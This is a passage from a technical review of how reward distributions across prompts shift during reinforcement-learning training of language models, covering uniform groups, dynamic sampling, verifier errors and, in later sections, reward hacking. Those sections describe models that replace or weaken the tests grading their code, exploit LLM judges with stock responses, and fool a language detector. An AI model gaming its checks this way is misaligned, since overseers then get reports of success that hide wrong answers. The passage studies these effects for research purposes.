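Yang found that token limits can have a large effect on comparisons before and after training. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the base models finished between 12% and 65% of their physics answers. Across the released models, about 82% of the change in scores at those limits came from finishing more or fewer answers within the limit. One model, ProRL v2, finished 99% of its answers within 8,000 tokens, compared with 45% for its base model. Finishing more answers added 20 points to its physics score, while the change in the accuracy of its finished answers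 lowered the score slightly.

Token limits don't explain every zero, though. Gupta compared five versions of the Countdown model on 50 test prompts, with 64 attempts per prompt for each version. Of these prompts, 23 had success rates of at least 50% in every version, while 11 had no successes in any version. All 11 require multiplication or division, and 10 of them use four numbers. Doubling the token limit solved none of them. After no successes in 64 attempts, each version could still have a pass rate of up to 4.6% on these prompts, but the shared need for multiplication or division suggests a real limit of the model. Fifty prompts are too few to show how common such limits are.

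### The same pattern without reinforcement learning

Training without any reward can also move success rates further apart. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained robot controllers to imitate human demonstrations, using 200 demonstrations for each of five simulated manipulation tasks. They also trained a larger model on 65 household tasks with 100 demonstrations each. They measured pass@k by resetting the simulator to the same starting condition and letting the controller try k times.

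Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k. Later in training, pass@k at large k could fall while pass@1 held steady or improved. Pass@k can fall only if the controller becomes less likely to succeed from some starting conditions, and pass@1 can then hold steady or improve only if the controller becomes more likely to succeed from others. Sun and colleagues call this polarization. Their pass@k curves show that success rates moved apart but don't establish that they formed two separate peaks.

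Sun and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting. They trained two controllers on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared their predictions on situations neither had seen. The predictions became more alike, then drifted apart as each controller fitted the details of its own set. An exploit can't explain the result, because training never used the success check. Overfitting and groups that contain no successes are different mechanisms, but they have similar effects on the distribution of success rates.

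Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models when they fine-tuned a base model on a stronger model's answers, using only questions the base model could already sometimes solve. Accuracy rose on the easier questions and fell on the hardest ones, much as it had with reinforcement learning. Both results mean that comparing a run with an untrained model isn't enough to attribute two peaks to the reward. Supervised training on the same prompts for a similar number of steps is a better control.

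### What is missing for larger models

A growing upper peak is the most common result in these language-model runs. The lower end varies more between runs. It barely changed in Gupta's Countdown run, grew on the harder benchmarks used by Chen and colleagues, and stayed small under MaxRL.

Little of this evidence comes from large models. The largest model measured with 256 attempts per problem is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yang's comparison includes models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but mostly samples them eight times per problem. Because it compares released models with their base models, it can't show how the distribution changed during training.

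Even large jumps in pass rate between those two snapshots can overstate improvement. Yang looked for physics problems that the 32-billion-parameter model solved at least four times in eight, but that its base model got wrong in all eight attempts despite finishing each one. On six of the nine such problems, the two models' answers differed only in form. Other models' answers showed similar differences, such as 0.000225 g instead of 0.225 mg. The checker had rejected the base model's valid answers, so part of the apparent improvement was a change in notation.

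None of these studies includes a frontier model. To find out whether the same shapes appear in one, researchers would need to count accepted answers to the same prompts at several points in training, with the same token limit and answer checker each time. Eight rollouts per prompt would be enough to see a large upper peak. They would need hundreds of rollouts per prompt, and more than one training run per method, to tell whether prompts with pass rates near zero are lost, slow to improve, or solved once in a hundred attempts.

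## How does the handling of uniform groups change what the logs show?

Uniform groups use computing time and give the model little to learn from, so many trainers discard them, replace them or try to produce fewer of them. These choices affect which rewards are logged, so both peaks can shrink or disappear in the log while the model's pass rates stay the same.

### What moves the model when a group is uniform

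Even when a group is uniform, a KL penalty and other prompts' mixed groups can still change the model, as can an advantage formula that gives uniform groups a non-zero value. (Optimisers with momentum also keep moving the weights for a while after the gradient has stopped.)

The KL penalty can only pull the model back toward the reference model, where the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. If a run starts at the reference model and every group is uniform, the model should therefore not change. Once a mixed group has moved the model, the penalty acts on every prompt in the batch, including those with uniform groups.

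*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares GRPO training on ordinary problems from the MATH benchmark with training on problems whose groups are almost always uniform. To find the uniform cases, the researchers drew 512 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and collected 190 MATH problems that the model had either passed every time or failed every time. In training on these 190 problems, the advantage signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

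The formula predicts this, but the penalty has no effect until the model has changed, so something else must have changed it first. Occasional mixed groups are a likely cause. A problem with no successes in 512 attempts can still have a pass rate of up to 0.6%, and at that rate about one in 22 groups of eight contains a success. The average advantage, which the paper tracks, is also a poor measure of signal. GRPO's advantages sum to zero in mixed groups too, so their average over rollouts is always zero. An average over tokens can differ from zero, but only because accepted and rejected answers have different lengths. The share of mixed groups would be a more direct measure.

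### Dropping uniform groups removes both peaks

The best-known way to handle uniform groups is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*. The trainer samples 16 rollouts for each prompt, discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. In their runs on Qwen2.5-32B, the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising, so each batch had fewer and fewer useful groups. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes they made to GRPO, and it raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 42% to 50%.

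If the trainer logs rewards after this filter, the histogram of group means has no bars at 0 or 1. The average reward changes too. For a prompt with pass rate p, the mean reward among its mixed groups is

$$\frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

When uniform groups are filtered out, a prompt with p = 0.9 and G = 8 has an expected pass rate of 0.82 in the remaining groups. This average can't exceed 7/8 however good the model gets, or fall below 1/8 however bad it is. True pass rates of 0.95 and 0.99 give 0.85 and 0.87, so the filtered rewards are nearly the same for a prompt that the model fails once in 20 attempts and one that it fails once in 100.

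The last two columns of this table are for a stricter filter, which keeps only groups with two to six successes out of eight. The results for low pass rates mirror those for high pass rates.

| Pass rate p | Mixed groups | Mean reward in mixed groups | Groups with 2–6 successes | Mean reward in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.50 | 93% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 94% | 0.68 | 74% | 0.63 |
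| 0.9 | 57% | 0.82 | 19% | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.87 | 0.3% | 0.75 |

A filtered reward curve can fall while the model improves on every prompt. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and half 0.2, and training raises these to 0.99 and 0.3. The average pass rate over all prompts rises from 0.55 to 0.645. Among mixed groups of eight, the average falls from 0.48 to 0.36. This happens because most groups from the easy prompts are now all-pass, and the filter removes them.

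*DAPO* reports that the final training reward often has little correlation with validation accuracy and attributes this to overfitting. If the reward was recorded after uniform groups were filtered out, the filtering alone could also have weakened the correlation.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling narrows training to prompts of middling difficulty by discarding most hard and most easy ones. But ordinary GRPO gets no reward gradient from uniform groups either. Dynamic sampling replaces them with more mixed groups, and the range of difficulty among the mixed groups stays the same. It doesn't make a hard prompt more likely to produce a success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling and amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts, but this leaves the same gap in the log.

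*Reinforce-Ada* proposes adaptive sampling instead of a fixed group size. When the number of rollouts varies between prompts, the log has to include it, and the stopping rule can bias the recorded pass rates. If a trainer samples each prompt until its first success and records one success divided by the number of attempts, the average recorded pass rate for a prompt with p = 0.1 would be 0.26.

The number of discarded groups helps recover the missing peaks only if the log records why each group was discarded. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, describes generating up to three to nine times more samples than usual for each batch. Some of the discarded samples came from uniform groups, but many others were usable and were discarded only because the batch was already full. The developers also tried saving these usable samples for the next batch, so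 some of that batch's rewards came from an earlier version of the model.

### Keeping only prompts of middling difficulty

A trainer can also discard mixed groups that are close to uniform. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with groups of 16 and kept a group only if its observed pass rate fell between two thresholds. Without a filter, the model averaged 26.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. Dropping only uniform groups gave 27.3%, and keeping only groups with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 gave 30.1%.

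Some of these differences are probably noise. One variant that dropped all-fail groups but kept all-pass ones scored 24.9%, 1.4 points worse than no filter, although replacing all-fail groups should do no harm because they contribute little or no gradient. The 3.8-point gain from the middle band is more convincing, and a 7B model gained 2.2 points from the same thresholds.

The theoretical argument for the middle band is weaker. Bae and colleagues consider the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β and claim that its divergence from the starting policy is at least p(1−p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 0.5. The claim fails at exactly that point, where the divergence is log cosh(1/(2β)), which is always less than the claimed minimum of 1/(8β²). The expression is really an approximation for strong penalties. The exact divergence is largest at

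$$p = \beta - \frac{1}{e^{1/\beta} - 1}$$

This is 0.42 for β = 1 but 0.10 for β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the same argument would favour hard prompts.

A symmetric filter of this kind keeps the logged reward near 0.5 for the whole run, so a flat curve doesn't show whether the model is learning. To find out, Bae and colleagues saved the filtered batches and tested other checkpoints on them. The model in training had an average pass rate of about 0.5 on each new batch, while the starting model did progressively worse on later batches, so the problems were getting harder and the model was improving enough to keep pace.

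### Replaying partial attempts

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes where some rollouts start. The trainer samples eight rollouts per prompt and discards uniform groups. Groups with three, four or five successes go straight into training. If a group has one or two successes, the trainer also saves the beginning of a successful rollout and has the model continue from there in a new group. If a group has six or seven successes, the trainer does the same with the beginning of a failed rollout.

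A controller adjusts the length of the saved beginning to keep the average pass rate of the new groups near 50%. The loss excludes the replayed tokens, so the model learns only from its own continuations. With Qwen3-14B on software-engineering tasks, this method reached the ordinary run's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. Each score averages eight evaluation runs, but the comparison doesn't include multiple training seeds.

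In an ordinary mathematics run with a 4B model, 51.3% of groups were uniform, even though the training set excluded problems that the starting model had solved in at least six of eight attempts. With the new method, 26.8% of replayed groups were uniform. But 54.2% of fresh groups in the same run were uniform, so the model hadn't become less polarised on the original prompts.

The controller kept the average pass rates of replayed groups between 0.485 and 0.515, whichever kind of group they came from, but left individual pass rates widely spread. If each replayed attempt had a 50% chance of success, under 1% of these groups would have been uniform. The actual share is higher than the 22% that evenly spread pass rates would give. One likely reason is that a saved beginning often either includes the decisive step, which makes success almost certain, or stops short of it.

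A replayed group measures the chance of success from its starting point, not the prompt's pass rate, so pooling replayed and fresh groups can create an apparent improvement. If a third of the logged groups in this run were replays, 45% of all groups would be uniform. That is less than in the ordinary run, even though this run's fresh groups were uniform slightly more often.

Changing the sampling temperature can have a similar effect. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature based on each prompt's history, to recover a training signal from prompts that have stopped giving one. If a prompt has only two possible answers, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, which turns a pass rate of 0.98 into 0.875. The chance that all eight samples in a group pass then drops from 85% to 34%, even though the model's weights haven't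 changed.

### Scoring against a fixed reference

Another option is to keep uniform groups and give them a non-zero advantage. Nie and colleagues replace the group mean with a fixed reference:

$$A = 2r - 1$$

An accepted rollout gets +1 and a rejected one gets −1, whatever rewards the other rollouts in its group get. In an all-fail group, training makes all the sampled answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, including any correct ones. Updates from all-fail groups provably raise, on average, the chance of at least one success in G attempts.

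They compared this with the group mean in their GSM8K runs, testing each model by always choosing the most probable next token. (Their baseline has the label DrGRPO, but unlike the Dr. GRPO described earlier, it divides by the standard deviation.)

| Group size | Fixed reference | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.8% (7 seeds) | 28.4% (7 seeds) |
| 8 | 85.8% (5 seeds) | 81.7% (7 seeds) |

The untrained model scored 25.5%, so with groups of four the group-mean method learned almost nothing. Nie and colleagues attribute this to coverage, because 69% of its groups were uniform and gave it no signal. But mixed groups make up for most of what the uniform groups don't provide. By their own calculation for p = 0.25 and G = 4, the average update is 1.425 times the gradient of p with the group mean and 2 times with the fixed reference. If a prompt's pass rate is exactly 0 or 1, the fixed reference's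 average update is also zero, so it adds only noise on that prompt.

The 256-token limit in training may explain part of the 45-point gap. If all four answers to a prompt are too long, the fixed reference discourages them immediately, while the group-mean method gets no signal until one answer finishes and passes. In a separate test with random sampling and a 512-token limit, the two methods scored 93.2% and 85.3%, a gap of about 8 points. The smaller gap fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the test used only 200 questions and one checkpoint per method.

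The results for groups of eight come from a different configuration, with a 192-token limit, so they don't isolate the effect of group size. The advantage of the fixed reference also didn't carry over to MATH-500, where the fixed reference averaged 29.3% over three seeds with groups of eight, against 32.3% for the group mean. Nie and colleagues didn't compare the fixed reference with dynamic sampling.

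A fixed reference doesn't change the logged rewards, but any metric that identifies uniform groups by their zero advantages would be zero throughout the run, however many groups were uniform.

### What to log

With the fixed reference and groups of four, the share of all-fail groups fell from 70% to 10% during one run, while the mean reward rose from 0.21 to 0.76. A mixed group of four has a mean between 0.25 and 0.75, so between 34% and 71% of groups must have been all-pass by the end. Uniform groups of both kinds therefore made up 44% to 81% of the total, compared with 70% to 88% at the start. Their combined share may hardly have changed, as in Gupta's Countdown run, even though the model improved substantially, so the logs need separate entries for all-fail and all-pass groups.

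In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) count all-pass and all-fail groups together. In a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight, they found these zero-variance groups in 53.6% of early training steps and 61.8% of late ones. They conclude that the problem doesn't go away as the model improves. But the share would also rise if the model solved more prompts on all eight attempts, and the combined figure doesn't show whether that happened.

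Their figure is a share of steps, which can be very different from a share of groups. The two are probably the same in this run, because each step seems to have had one group of eight. On that assumption, the uniform groups' roughly 46 million tokens over 9,922 steps come to about 580 tokens per rollout, which is a plausible length for a MATH answer. Nie and colleagues' log for groups of four has four groups per step, and 69% of the groups were uniform. If the groups were independent, about 99% of steps had at least one uniform group, and 23% had only uniform groups. Any of these three percentages could appear on a dashboard as the "zero-variance ratio".

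Metrics also differ in what must be equal for a group to count as uniform. The metric in the verl-omni documentation counts prompts whose rewards are identical, while *DAPO* filters on whether the answers are correct and adds a length penalty to the reward. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and one is too long, dynamic sampling discards the group as all-fail, but a metric based on reward variance counts it as mixed. A metric computed after filtering may show no uniform groups. Before comparing the shares from two runs, it helps to check each trainer's code for the unit it counts, the quantity it compares, and whether it does this before or after filtering.

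A trainer can avoid most of these ambiguities by writing one record for every group it samples, including the groups it later discards. Each record should contain:

- the prompt's identifier and the training step
- the number of rollouts and the number that the verifier accepted
- the number of rollouts that hit the token limit, and whether the trainer counted them as failures or left them out
- the sampling temperature, the model version, and whether the rollouts started from a replayed beginning
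- whether the group went into training and, if not, why.

Prompt identifiers matter because a filtered log omits a prompt's groups both when every attempt passes and when every attempt fails. If a prompt's groups had three successes, then five, then six, and the prompt never appears again, the model may have started passing every attempt or failing every attempt, or the trainer may not have drawn the prompt again. If the discarded groups are also logged with their prompt identifiers, readers can check which of these happened.

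Truncation counts show how much of the lower peak comes from unfinished answers. In *DAPO*, leaving such answers out of the loss instead of penalizing them raised the baseline from 30% to 36% on AIME 2024.

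## What do verifier errors and exploits do to the peaks?

The calculations so far assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. When it makes mistakes, a prompt's pass rate p differs from its true success rate g, the probability that a rollout is correct. Random errors move both peaks in p inward. Errors that repeat on the same prompts add prompts near p = 0 and p = 1, and an exploit that works on every prompt can remove the lower peak.

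### Random errors pull both peaks inward

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a correct one with probability m, whatever the answer looks like. An unreliable test server, or a language model that judges answers with some randomness, can make errors roughly like this. Then

$$p = (1-m)\,g + f\,(1-g) = f + (1-f-m)\,g$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier by the probability f that it passes a wrong answer and the probability m that it rejects a correct one. A prompt that the model can never solve then has a pass rate of f, and one that it always solves has a pass rate of 1 − m. With f = 0.05 and m = 0.1, every pass rate lies between 0.05 and 0.9.

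In groups of eight, the verifier rejects all the rollouts on an impossible prompt with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and accepts all the rollouts on a fully solved prompt with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Without errors, both figures would be 100%. The tallest bars are still at 0/8 and 8/8, so the shift isn't visible in groups this small. With 64 rollouts per prompt, only 3.8% of the impossible prompts would score 0/64 and only 0.1% of the solved ones would score 64/64. The peaks would be near 3/64 and 58/64.

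Random errors can make a log look healthier than it is. If half the prompts are impossible and half are fully solved, an accurate verifier produces only uniform groups. With these error rates, 45% of the groups are mixed, all because of verifier errors.

The end bars also limit how common random errors can be. The model passed all 64 attempts on 7.2% of the Big-Math problems, which implies that m is at most about 4%, and failed all 64 on 4.0%, which implies that f is at most about 5%. These limits apply only to errors that occur independently on each attempt and are equally likely on every problem.

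At these error rates, random errors don't change the direction of training on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, explains that subtracting the group mean cancels f and leaves a signal 1 − f − m times its usual size, or 0.85 here. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that GRPO and similar methods make correct answers more likely when this factor is positive and wrong answers more likely when it is negative.

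GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the slowdown uneven, though. In the one-parameter model used earlier, with θ now the log-odds of a correct answer, the speed in large groups is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{(1-f-m)\,g(1-g)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

At g = 0.5 this is 15% slower than with an accurate verifier. At g = 0.01 it is 2.8 times slower, and at g = 0.001 it is eight times slower, because false positives keep the standard deviation high on prompts where it would otherwise be tiny. So with large groups, random errors slow learning most on the hardest prompts. With groups of eight, GRPO has already lost most of its speed on hard prompts, and these error rates reduce it by only about another fifth.

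Published error rates are not always values of f or m. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. This differs from m, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker had accepted half of all answers, and all of those were correct, m would be about 28%.

The theory also depends on the errors being unrelated to the answer's content. Cai and colleagues tested errors that varied with answer format, with f = 0.2 and m set to 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Although 1 − f − m was positive for every format, uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average pass@1 on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

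### Errors that repeat on the same prompts

If a prompt's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so the pass rate is the probability that the model gives the wrong answer in the key. That probability is usually close to zero and stays there however capable the model becomes. But if the wrong answer is a common mistake, the model will sometimes give it and earn a reward. Training can then push the prompt into the upper peak, even though every accepted answer is wrong.

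A check that accepts anything fixes the pass rate at one, and the log looks the same as it would for a prompt the model has mastered. More rollouts don't help, because a prompt with either fault stays in its end bar whether it gets 64 rollouts or 6,400.

Many real faults lie between these extremes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two code benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the checked tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A weak test suite consistently accepts certain wrong programs and rejects others.

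To measure the effect of training on such tests, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection for 400 steps, with groups of eight. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task and flagged the tasks where some solutions passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

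During training on the original tests, the share of such solutions was 43.8 percentage points higher on flagged tasks than on the others. It didn't grow over the 400 steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Rewards were about 8 points higher than they should have been, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the larger test set. (Some of the disagreements were the larger set's fault. Zhang's audit confirmed that 48% of the 2,821 accepted solutions in question were really wrong.)

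Weak tests can raise the pass rates of some prompts and not others, even if the model hasn't learned any exploit. A prompt with weak tests reaches the upper peak only if nearly all of the model's answers are either correct or wrong in ways the tests miss.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Systematic errors do more damage when the model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an accurate verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers. Both models started with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% when the verifier made no errors.

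Random errors only delayed learning, even at rates of 20% for false positives or 50% for false negatives. Systematic false negatives also only delayed it. In one test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, the other learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. A verifier like this would create a tall peak at a pass rate of zero early in training, and the peak would later disappear.

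Systematic false positives had lasting effects. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right number, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. True success then levelled off below the 90% reached with the accurate verifier, because almost every rollout got the same reward. When the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen keyword, the result depended on the keyword. One keyword was associated with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and true success plateaued. Another led the model to write code-like text with an invented result, and true success fell almost to zero.

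Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the trigger appears before training and whether responses that contain it tend to be right. Triggers that went with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common and mostly died out if they were rare. Common triggers that went with right answers caused plateaus.

The collapse contradicts the rule for random errors. The keyword verifier still accepted every correct answer, so m was 0 and the factor 1 − f − m could never be negative. But instead of staying constant, f rose as the model learned to use the keyword, so its low initial value did not predict the collapse.

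These experiments used four rollouts per problem and showed the model each problem only once, so the results are averages. Even so, if the verifier accepts almost every wrong answer as well as every correct one, nearly all groups are all-pass, and the histogram would have a single tall bar at 4/4 in both a plateau and a collapse.

### An exploit on a hard prompt and an easy one

Suppose the model uses an exploit with probability h and otherwise makes an honest attempt, which succeeds with probability g. If the exploit always works,

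$$p = h + (1-h)\,g$$

The table applies this to a hard prompt with g = 0.02 and an easy one with g = 0.95. In the table, every use of the exploit counts as a wrong answer.

| Exploit use h | Hard prompt: accepted | Hard prompt: correct | Easy prompt: accepted | Easy prompt: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.018 | 0.955 | 0.855 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.475 |
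| 0.9 | 0.902 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The exploit raises the hard prompt's pass rate much more than the easy prompt's, which has little room to rise. The gap between the two halves at h = 0.5 and disappears at h = 1. So if an exploit works on every prompt and the model uses it on all of them, the lower peak disappears. A tall remaining peak at zero is evidence that the model has not come to rely on this kind of exploit.

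The lower peak crosses the middle of the histogram as it rises. About 15% of groups of eight on the hard prompt are mixed before the exploit appears, compared with more than 99% at h = 0.5. The share of uniform groups therefore falls, then rises again as h approaches 1. The new mixed groups also speed up the peak's rise, because nearly all the rewards in them go to the exploit.

If h is the same on every prompt, the formula is the random-error formula with f = h and m = 0. At any one moment, the exploit has the same effect on pass rates as a verifier that accepts a share h of wrong answers at random. Unlike that verifier's error rate, h can grow over time.

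An exploit that works on only some prompts leaves two peaks. If the model uses it on every prompt, the pass rate is 1 where it works and 0 where it doesn't, so even easy prompts can end up at 0. If the model learns where the exploit works and tries to solve the other prompts legitimately, the lower peak contains only hard prompts on which the exploit fails.

### Why exploits spread faster on hard prompts

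The value of h can differ across prompts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports tests of five models on three puzzle games with built-in loopholes and five levels of difficulty. In most model-game combinations, the model used the loopholes more often as the game got harder. The tests involved no training, and each model played each level of a game only ten times.

If h is 0.9 on the hard prompt and 0.1 on the easy one, their pass rates are 0.90 and 0.955, but their true success rates are 0.002 and 0.855. The pass rates therefore form one peak, although the true success rates still form two.

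Liu's model of shared strategies gives a rough idea of why difficulty matters during training. Give the model one honest strategy and an exploit that works on every prompt, and let the exploit start at 0.1% of rollouts. In that model, the time until the exploit reaches half of all rollouts is

$$\tau = \frac{\ln 999}{1-\bar g}$$

where ḡ is the average success of honest attempts. The time is 7 units if every prompt has g = 0.02, 13 if half have 0.02 and half 0.95, and 138 if all have 0.95. These times hold honest success fixed. If training raises it in the meantime, the exploit spreads even more slowly.

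An exploit that works on a share a of the prompts spreads only if a exceeds ḡ. In the half-and-half case ḡ is 0.485, so an exploit that works on 60% of prompts takes over and one that works on 40% dies out. (As before, this assumes that the model can't choose its strategy by reading the prompt.)

Results from training runs are consistent with the direction of this prediction. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using language models to judge its mathematics answers. These judges sometimes accept short stock responses that contain no solution. The base model's accuracy was 16.6% on the hard problems and 76.1% on the easy ones. The study compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the model learned an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse. Three of the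 other five pairs used a judge that accepted almost none of the stock responses, so the model had little to exploit.

Lyu and colleagues point to the advantage formula. On a hard prompt, an accepted exploit is often the only accepted rollout in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy prompt. They had planted the stock responses in the model's fine-tuning data because the model almost never produced them on its own. When they didn't plant them, no exploit took hold in 300 steps. The result therefore concerns how an exploit spreads once the model has some tendency to use it.

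Some exploits of their judges also worked on only some prompts. In two settings, the model first settled on a response that the judge had accepted in an earlier audit, on 61% of the problems in one setting and 69% in the other. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same problem and response, a model that always gave this response would have a pass rate of 1 on about two thirds of the problems and 0 on the rest, regardless of difficulty. In three of the four runs with these settings, the model had switched by step 300 to a response that the judge accepted on 86% or 90% of the audit problems. The lower peak would then have shrunk without the model getting any better at mathematics.

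### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where rewarded and true success are both easy to measure. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks the solution. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle, or weakening the test. A hidden check against the original puzzle determines whether the answer is correct.

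Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to exploit the environment. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, of which 1.2% were exploits. After this, several of them began exploiting the environment within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, though Llama-3.1-8B still didn't.

| Model | Preparation | Accepted errors, most probable token | Accepted errors, random sampling |
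|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | fine-tuned first | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 60.7% | 60.0% |

Once exploitation began, true success fell in the 7B model and stopped improving in the 3B model. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the 7B run, accepted errors stayed near zero and true success reached about 78%.

The paper reports averages over puzzles, but an average this high says something about the lower peak. With random sampling, at least 85% of the 7B model's rollouts passed the test. If a share s of the puzzles had pass rates below 0.1, the average could be at most 1 − 0.9s, so s can't exceed 17%. The same calculation gives a limit of 44% for the 3B model, which leaves room for a large lower peak. (That limit ignores its correct answers, so the true one is lower.)

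The 3B model used the exploit on 60.7% of puzzles, and its probability of doing so may have varied a lot between puzzles. If every puzzle had involved a single choice with a 60% probability of the exploit, always taking the more probable option would have produced the exploit every time. But the model reasons before it chooses, and one fixed line of reasoning per puzzle could behave much like a random draw, so a similar rate could arise without much variation between puzzles.

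### LeetCode problems with a test loophole

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B can replace the tests that evaluate its program. In early runs on LeetCode problems, the model replaced the tests or tried to in 0.09% of responses before RL training. It began to exploit the loophole regularly after about 80 to 100 training steps. By step 200, about 79% of its responses to evaluation problems were wrong but accepted, and another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

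At least 93% of responses therefore earned the reward, while at most 21% were correct. No more than 8% of the evaluation problems can have had pass rates below 0.1, by the calculation used for Countdown-Code. The lower peak had nearly disappeared, as the exploit model predicts for a loophole that works on every problem. However, the model treats exploits and correct answers as mutually exclusive, and a program can contain both, as the 14% did.

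Problem difficulty also affected how often and how early runs learned to exploit. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) added easier problems to the training set until the starting success rate was 49%. Without a monitor to catch exploits, every run on the original hard set learned the exploit, compared with 60% of runs on the easier set, where exploitation began about 70 steps later on average.

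*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the largest collection of such runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters in 325 runs, most of them on 992 LeetCode problems with the test loophole. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. Models that exploited more often before training didn't always reach onset earlier, and repeated runs of the same setup varied.

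Deng and colleagues found that onset came earlier with more rollouts per prompt, as expected if a rare exploit must appear in a sample before training can reward it. But they measured onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt contained four times as many rollouts as one with 16, so the exploit may not have needed fewer rollouts in total to spread. Onset also came early when training went from easy problems to hard ones. They suggest that correct answers late in such training are too rare to compete with the exploit. Choosing better orders delayed onset by 97% on average.

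The SimHack simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit, and anything else for each problem, and estimates how a reward on one problem changes these probabilities on the others. It predicted the median onset for new setups with an average error of 11.3%. Rewarding an exploit on certain problems appears to spread it to other problems much more than rewarding it elsewhere does, so problems may not all move from the lower peak at the same time.

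Two of the paper's definitions affect how its results translate into pass rates. A correct program counts as an exploit if it also replaces the tests with weaker ones, so a 50% exploit rate doesn't mean that half of all rollouts are accepted errors. The reward includes 0.5 points for code that compiles as well as 3 points for passing, so a group with no accepted rollouts can still have unequal rewards.

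None of these papers publishes a histogram of per-prompt pass rates before and after an exploit took over. Their averages limit how large the lower peak can be at the end, but can't show whether the prompts' pass rates moved through the middle together or jumped from one end to the other at different times.

Deng and colleagues have recorded data that could help, and they plan to release it. They sampled 1,024 rollouts before training for each problem with the test loophole, enough for an accurate starting histogram, and logged every rollout with its label during training. A typical run lasted about 220 steps with 16 problems per step, so each problem came up only three or four times, usually with 16 rollouts each time. That is too little data to follow a single problem closely, but combining the ten repeated runs of one setup would give about 160 rollouts per problem at each stage.

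## Which splits in reward call for an investigation, and what can rewards alone prove?

Training can produce two peaks without any exploit, and an exploit that works on every prompt can remove one of them, so the number of peaks is a poor indicator of exploits. A more useful check is to predict how pass rates should change if the model is only getting better at the task, then look for prompts whose pass rates changed in some other way.

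### Predicting the next checkpoint

One test samples 128 rollouts for each of several hundred fixed prompts at one checkpoint, then 64 for each at the next, with the same temperature, token limit and verifier. It keeps every group, including those whose rollouts all receive the same reward, and uses none of the rollouts for training.

A beta-binomial fit to the first counts estimates the distribution of pass rates. It also improves the estimate for each prompt. Under Beta(0.27, 0.57), the earlier fit to the GSM8K results, a prompt with k successes in 64 attempts has an expected pass rate of

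$$\frac{k + 0.27}{64 + 0.84}$$

With no successes, that is about 0.4%, well below the 95% upper bound of 4.6%.

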